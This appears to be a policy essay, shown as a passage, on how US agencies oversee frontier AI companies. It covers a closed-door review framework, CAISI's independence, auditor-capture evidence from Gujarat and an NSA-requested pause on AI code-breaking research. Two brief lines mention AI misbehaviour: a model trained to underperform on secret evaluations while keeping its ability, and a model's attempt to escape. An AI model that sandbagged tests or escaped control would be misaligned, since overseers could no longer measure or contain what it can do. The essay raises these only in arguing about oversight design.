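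AI companies have a good reason to hire former intelligence officers, because foreign spies are targeting the companies and these officers know how spies work. There is no evidence that any of these people favoured an AI company while in government. But serving officials can see where their former colleagues have gone, and this matters most at the NSA because of its role in the model reviews.

### Rules written with the largest firms

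The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models is the clearest current example of large companies having better access than others. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. Officials then showed the finished text to selected companies but didn't let them photograph or scan it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Even the companies that saw it are therefore relying partly on memory. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from these discussions.

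Consulting industry about technical rules is normal and often useful. But when an American agency writes a binding regulation, it usually publishes a draft for public comment and then explains its changes. Here, outsiders can't compare the draft with the final text or see what the companies asked for. The final version has no process for publicly reporting incidents. Large developers might well prefer that, but nobody has shown that they asked for it.

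Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House had still not released it in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including who had access to the framework.

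A company that has seen the rules can plan a release around a review of up to 30 days, while a rival may not know whether its model is likely to need one. The framework also covers which "trusted partners" get new models early. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) puts the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A security company on that list could offer customers better protection than a competitor left off it.

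The complaint is weaker for developers of open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes these models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. Many of the developers who were left out therefore face no review, although they could still lose business to firms that get the best closed models early. Axios reports that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews. This makes it harder for a company to get its way by winning over a single reviewer, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to work out who softened a decision.

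White House officials say they are talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, and that unclassified documents don't have to be public. A better defence of the secrecy is that it protects the tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worried American officials. The coalition accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts.

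The executive order classifies only the tests and the threshold, not the framework as a whole. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the limits that trigger a review, such as a chip's performance, and keeps its assessment methods secret. Officials could also publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review here, the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners, since none of these would help anyone cheat on a test.

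### CAISI's money and independence

A body that tests models for the government needs some independence from both the companies and the White House. CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for a November 2026 story that ABC News carried. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If it did, companies could influence their overseer by lobbying the president's staff, without talking to the people who run the tests.

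*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House cited national security in June when it told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. There may be good reasons to withhold the details of a hacking test, but it's difficult to see why every result must be secret. Publication also protected the centre's staff, because readers could have noticed if a later report on a similar model was suspiciously mild.

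Some people think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its $10 million a year is too little to repeat many of the companies' tests, so it has to take more of what they say on trust. A larger budget might therefore make it more independent of the companies, even as it lost some independence from the president. If its next budget doesn't grow, the centre will have given up some independence and got little in return.

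OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This request doesn't make the money suspect, but a permanent budget set in law would be safer than one that depends on the goodwill of the White House or the companies.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best evidence about how to prevent capture comes from an experiment with polluting factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required such factories to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

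The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. In each region, the researchers randomly put half of them under the new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
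- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a perfect score. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

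The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also fairly simple to measure. An engineer can repeat a reading a few weeks later, but judging whether a model might deceive its developer involves much more interpretation. And corruption in Gujarat was unusually blatant, with some audits selling for less than the cost of taking the readings.

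Even so, the old system closely resembles what American AI companies have promised. The signatories of the White House accord will hire their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers pay the firms that check them each year. Congress could instead collect a fee from developers and have the Commerce Department assign auditors at random from an approved list. Random assignment would matter less with so few qualified groups, but a company still couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A second team could repeat one test in five, and the company would learn which ones only when the team arrived.

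### Safeguards for government staff

Rotation is the most familiar safeguard for resident officials, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gujarat barred audit firms from working at the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the audits were still corrupt. Auditors who had to leave one factory still wanted work from others. The New York Fed also tried to move examiners every few years. Rotation limits friendships without changing who pays or promotes people, and each move loses some knowledge of the company. A posting of about two years is still sensible, but it is unlikely to do much by itself.

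Posting officials in pairs makes it harder for a company to win them over than if each worked alone. It won't help much if both report to the same cautious boss, since Segarra had a whole team around her. The study of bank ratings suggests that pairing officials from different agencies would work better, because federal and state examiners reached different conclusions about the same banks. One official could come from CAISI and the other from an Energy Department laboratory, and each could write an assessment before seeing the other's. If the two assessments differed widely, headquarters would know to look more closely.

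A separate reporting line also needs careful design. Segarra had specialist bosses outside the Goldman team as well as a manager on site, but that didn't protect her finding. She had offered to submit it and then accept being overruled. An AI programme should make this the rule, with residents filing their findings unedited and supervisors who disagreed adding their reasons in writing. The company could correct factual errors in a separate note but couldn't edit the finding. This would cost almost nothing, and an inspector general could later see exactly where a warning had been weakened.

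Federal law offers a model for cooling-off periods. A senior examiner generally can't take a paid job with a bank for a year after overseeing it. Most other officials face looser rules, which restrict contact with their old agency but don't stop them from joining a company. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that federal salaries cluster just below the level where some of these restrictions begin. Apparently some officials give up pay to avoid the restrictions, so the rules affect their decisions well before they leave.

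But a strict ban would put off the technical staff whom the government already struggles to hire. A year away from frontier AI also sets a researcher back more than a year away from banking sets back an examiner, because knowledge of AI goes out of date so quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to bar residents from joining the host company for one year but let them join a university, an evaluation group or another developer. Residents should also have to report any job talks with their host at once and stop working on its case.

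Public summaries would let outsiders look for signs of capture. De Mooy suggests annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. She also wants prompt notice whenever a review leads to restrictions. There is some evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour. Johnson found in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that when the American workplace safety agency issued a press release about one employer's violations, others nearby improved as much as they would have after 210 extra inspections. There is less evidence that publicity keeps overseers honest. The New York Fed kept Beim's report secret until a commission on the financial crisis released it in 2011, and even then hardly anyone noticed it.

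Congress can see information that the public can't, so a resident programme could send the relevant committees a classified report every six months, listing each serious finding, what the company did about it and any finding that a supervisor changed. Congressional attention sometimes produces a quick response. The Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials shortly before a Senate hearing on the Segarra recordings in 2014. But Congress mostly reacts to scandals, and committees might stop reading the reports if they were dull.

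Smaller developers also need access to liaisons. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative began mainly with large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to make the membership rules clearer. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to take public comment and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A similar approach would work for liaisons. Posting an official to every small developer would be wasteful, but one office could serve them all. It could give them the same unclassified warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI receive, and tell any developer that asked whether its next model was likely to need a review.

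## Companies drawn into the security state

Close contact between officials and AI companies risks capture. It also carries the opposite risk, that a company starts to work as an arm of the security agencies and outsiders end up knowing less about AI than before. This worry was mostly hypothetical until late 2026, when news reports revealed that frontier developers had stopped a line of research at the NSA's request.

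### How a warning channel could turn into control

The worry has four steps: agencies gain knowledge and leverage, cleared staff take on lasting duties of secrecy, safety findings become secret, and the company comes to depend on officials' goodwill. Only some of these steps follow from having a channel to the government.

Agencies would certainly gain knowledge. Even a liaison who sees only what the company chooses to show will learn which teams matter and roughly when the next model is due. To have leverage, officials must also be able to give the company something or take something away. The US government can already do both without a liaison, through contracts and export controls, but the liaison's knowledge helps officials work out where pressure would hurt the company.

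Cleared employees sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement that covers only classified information, but in practice it can also deter them from discussing unclassified information. An engineer who hears the same fact from a colleague and in a classified briefing may not know whether repeating it is a crime, so a cautious engineer will not repeat it.

Classification rules don't ordinarily cover a company's own safety findings, even if the company talks to an agency. The findings can become secret if government scientists run a test with secret questions, or if the company signs a contract that gives the government control of the results. Congress can also restrict private knowledge by law, as it did with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office order inventors to keep their own inventions secret. A company may also agree to keep its findings private at an official's request.

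Companies come to depend on officials' goodwill slowly, and mainly where officials have a lot of discretion. The owner of a nuclear plant can point to its licence if an official makes an unreasonable demand. An AI developer that receives warnings, contracts and quick reviews as favours has no such document, and could lose all those favours by refusing a request.

### The pause in cryptography research

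In the private talks that began in the summer, the companies said they had not broken commonly used encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power, according to VandeHei. The NSA asked them to pause this research. The New York Times reported that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

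| Company | Start of the pause | First press report of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | New York Times, 3 December |
| OpenAI | Date unknown | The Information, 30 November |
| Google | November 2026 | Reuters, 6 December |

Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused the research, while VandeHei thought it unclear whether all had. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause.

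The NSA has since sent the companies draft rules, according to the Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

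### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

The first argument for the rules is that encryption is hard to replace. A software maker can often repair a flaw in a program within weeks, but a weakness in the mathematics of a common encryption method affects nearly everyone online, and moving to a new method can take years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. Anyone who knows the attack is a possible target for thieves, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

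On a 6 December podcast, Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award, argues that cryptography grows stronger when people test it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

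Some mathematical discoveries have stayed secret for years. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. Academics published it independently about 16 years later. In 1973 a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency devised a version of public-key encryption, which now protects most internet commerce. American academics published essentially the same method four years later. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Many more do now, and they have AI to help them, so the four-year lead is probably the better guide to how long a similar secret would last today.

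The secret has to last only until people have replaced the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Counting from October, when Anthropic paused, Chinese models would then reach the same level around January. If the gap is instead the seven to eight months that Rosen and Covino estimated in the spring, they would reach it in May or June. Either date would leave little time to spare, but both are rough. The overall gap between models may differ from the gap in cryptography, and a capable model finds an attack only if someone has it look for one.

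This supports keeping the details of an attack secret for some months while people repair their systems, but it is a much weaker argument for stopping research. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, or about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. If the pause also covers the newer encryption standards, American developers will have stopped looking for weaknesses in them just as everyone else starts to rely on them.

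The limit on customers is the easiest of the three draft rules to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding similar safeguards. However, academics who test encryption would need a way to get permission.

The clearance rule looks the worst because clearances take so long. A researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 7 December 2026 and waited the average 243 days would receive it on 7 August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced the weak encryption in their own systems before then.

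Giving the NSA the first look could help because its mathematicians can judge a result quickly. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it has a reason to keep a new attack for itself. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, newspapers reported that the NSA had built a back door into a random-number generator that it had helped make an official standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. A first-look rule should set a short deadline for warning the people who rely on the weak encryption, and give someone outside the NSA the final decision on any delay.

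### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA has tried to restrain civilian cryptographers before. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineers' association, warning that researchers who published or presented their work might break arms export law. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after an outcry. Justice Department lawyers concluded the same year that the government could not constitutionally use export rules to make private researchers seek approval before publishing cryptographic ideas. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a voluntary agreement.

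The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and a committee of people with security clearances would advise on disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints would damage research and the public's security.

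Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom objected. The arrangement lost its importance as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad. It had more effect on companies with a lot to lose, such as Xerox, a large government contractor. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone who had received a copy for review then gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

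| | Review of papers, from 1981 | NSA's draft rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Finished papers | Research, customers' use of models, and findings |
| Can a researcher refuse? | Yes | Unclear |
| Who hears disputes? | A committee with clearances | Nobody announced so far |
| Are the terms public? | Yes | No |

The older system gave the NSA much less power and treated researchers more fairly. It also did little to keep cryptography secret, so an NSA official could reasonably argue that copying it would be pointless. But even in a stricter system, the committee and the published terms would let researchers contest a bad decision and let Congress see how often the agency objected.

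### What refusal cost Anthropic

The companies that paused had seen the Pentagon act against Anthropic for refusing its terms. During contract talks early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off and told its suppliers to do the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

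Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

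This dispute grew out of a purchase, and the Pentagon could have done the same to a company with no liaison or cleared staff. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that can update or withdraw its own model. Such a company might feel pressure to give the government a copy it can no longer change, and would then lose one of its few ways to enforce limits on use.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview during the dispute. By June it was placing about six of the company's engineers on site to help it use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026) of a *Financial Times* report. It is unconfirmed whether the agency uses the model for attacks. The engineers act as liaisons from the company to the government, and they probably learn more about the NSA's needs than a government liaison at Anthropic would learn about the company's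 safety problems.

Anthropic's refusal also seems to have won concessions. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May that a new contract left out the phrase "any lawful use" and would bar using the model on Americans' data. They said the White House wanted other companies to accept similar contracts. A developer whose product agencies badly want can evidently bargain, though a smaller one might not be able to.

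### From access to approval

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had let the agency see an unreleased model. Access can mean buying an ordinary subscription, running a copy on government computers or testing a model before release. Only testing before release gives the agency a chance to delay a product.

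VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption problem. He doesn't name the models or describe the legal basis, and some may be cases that are already public, such as the June withdrawal of Anthropic's two models. Reviews are supposed to be voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but a company that cannot release a model until officials are satisfied is in practice applying for a licence.

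Officials may also be choosing AI companies' customers. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that the partner lists for their restricted hacking models now need government approval. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate if companies treat government requests as orders because they fear the consequences of refusing.

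Personal ties have also grown closer. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. The others came from Meta and the defence software company Palantir. All four serve part-time as advisers, so their commissions are weak evidence that the military controls their companies. But an executive who is also an officer has duties to both the company and the Army, and colleagues may wonder which comes first when the company is deciding whether to resist a military request.

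### Whistleblowers and publication

Suppose an engineer with a clearance believes the government and the company are both playing down a weakness in encryption. If the details are classified, the engineer can't give them to a journalist, an uncleared member of the company's board or most outside lawyers. State law may protect employees who report a danger to a state attorney general, but it can't authorise them to hand over classified details.

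Federal law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI company employee who attends a briefing that isn't part of a government contract may not qualify. Congress should give the same right, and protection from retaliation, to everyone who receives classified information through an AI company. The company should also promise not to dismiss anyone for reporting a concern this way.

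A company that clears only a few people keeps most of its potential whistleblowers, because uncleared colleagues can still speak about what they know from their own work. The danger that problems will go unreported grows if managers start moving worrying projects into the cleared group. For example, information about a model's attempt to escape normally belongs to the company. If the only people who investigate the attempt have clearances and work in government rooms, they may come to treat the whole incident as secret.

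Secrecy also makes public safety reports harder to interpret. If a report leaves out a test of code-breaking ability, readers can't tell whether the result was dangerous, the result was embarrassing or nobody ran the test. Companies could at least state that they withheld a result, name its subject in general terms and say whether they withheld it by choice, by agreement with an agency or under a legal order. This would reveal very little to an attacker, and readers could see if omissions became more common.

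### Foreign staff and allied governments

The draft cryptography rules would affect foreign researchers much more than ordinary briefings do, because the rules could cut them off from their own work and not just from the government's secrets. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' research and then forbid them to read it. Their employers would have to seek exemptions or give the key projects to Americans. Some of the excluded researchers would probably move to companies abroad, where the NSA would have no say over their work.

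Allied governments can also lose access to new models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, whereas the British institute had been able to test Mythos Preview in the spring.

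The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction was short, and a brief head start for American defenders is a reasonable aim. But the restriction removed a second team of testers when a new model's risks were least understood. Britain had no legal right to test the models, and neither company publicly objected. An allied government that wants dependable access should negotiate it with Washington as well as the companies, and the agreement should set a maximum delay.

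### What happens without a regular channel

People who favour liaisons and briefings can reply that governments intervene anyway, and do it worse when they know less. The June order against Anthropic supports their argument, because it disrupted the government's own work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to the model. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the losses extended to the teams that test the security of the government's networks. The administration later lifted the restrictions. With a regular channel, the people drafting the order might have known what it would disrupt.

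But Anthropic and the government were already working together in June. Officials had helped test the model's safeguards for weeks, and the NSA used the company's technology. More contact wouldn't have helped unless it reached the people who made the decision. The cryptography case also shows that a good channel can lead to more restrictions, because the companies' early, voluntary reports prompted the NSA to ask for a pause.

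An abrupt public order is at least easier to challenge in court than a quiet request. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation and won in California. Informal pressure can also be illegal, since the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. But somebody has to sue and prove the coercion, and a company that has agreed to a request has little reason to do so. Its researchers and customers may not know about the request.

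Regular contact between companies and officials is likely to make government intervention better informed, but also easier to carry out and harder to see. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if officials must record their requests.

### Limits on how agencies use the channel

The government should first publish a written mandate for the liaison. It would list the liaison's purposes, such as warning of theft, receiving incident reports and arranging tests, and state that the liaison can't give orders or make contracts depend on cooperation. Officials who want a company to stop research, delay a model or withhold it from an ally should have to ask in writing. A named official would sign the request, give the reason, and state either its legal basis or that the company is free to refuse.

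Each request should expire after 30 days unless the official renews it. If Anthropic's pause had begun on 15 October, the NSA would have had to justify it again on 14 November and 14 December. The company should be allowed to tell its board and the relevant congressional committees about every request, including classified ones, as long as the people it tells have the right clearances.

A ban on intelligence collection through the liaison would protect customers. People tell AI models about their health, work and politics, and some users are foreign officials. The liaison should not search their conversations, recruit employees as informants or ask the company to alter a model to spy on someone. Agencies could still go to court for a customer's records, and the company could still report an attack it discovered. The awkward case is when an agency asks whether a suspected foreign hacker has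 an account. A workable rule would let the company answer if the hacker is targeting the company itself, and require legal process otherwise.

Such a ban is hard to check from outside, since a liaison can pass on a name in conversation. It would help to choose liaisons from an agency's defensive staff and to log every question they ask about a customer. The ban would also help the companies commercially. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, many foreign customers worried that American cloud services were open to the NSA, and an AI company with an NSA official in the building would face the same suspicion.

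Deadlines for declassification need to be much shorter than usual. Under Executive Order 13526, officials set a date or event for declassification when they classify something. If they can't settle on an earlier one, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. For threat information about AI companies, a default of one year with a review after 90 days would be more sensible, since ChatGPT is only four years old. An official who wanted longer would have to explain why to someone outside the agency. For a weakness in encryption, the trigger could be the date by which the most important systems have moved to the new standards. Cryptography is the hardest subject for such deadlines, because the order lets agencies keep information about code-breaking secret even beyond 25 years.

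Inspectors general are the obvious people to check the log of requests, because they can read classified records that private auditors can't. But their independence isn't fully secure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The inspector general's office should therefore also send its report on the log to the intelligence and commerce committees of Congress, whose members the president can't dismiss.

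A civilian host agency would keep routine contact away from people whose main job is spying. The Commerce Department is the natural candidate, since it houses CAISI and has historically controlled cryptography exports. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes the centre's experts as a trusted resource for leading American AI companies. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking, but that Commerce should also have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

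CAISI could run the channel and bring in NSA specialists for particular tests or briefings. The specialists would report their technical findings to both agencies but would not negotiate with the company alone. CAISI is too weak to insist on this, because it has little money and already reports informally to the White House. President Trump's AI task force could not replace it as a civilian host, because the task force's leader, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. Civilian control wouldn't guarantee gentler treatment, since Commerce administers many of the country's export controls, the kind of power the administration used against Anthropic in June. A company should therefore insist on the same written limits whichever agency sends the liaison.
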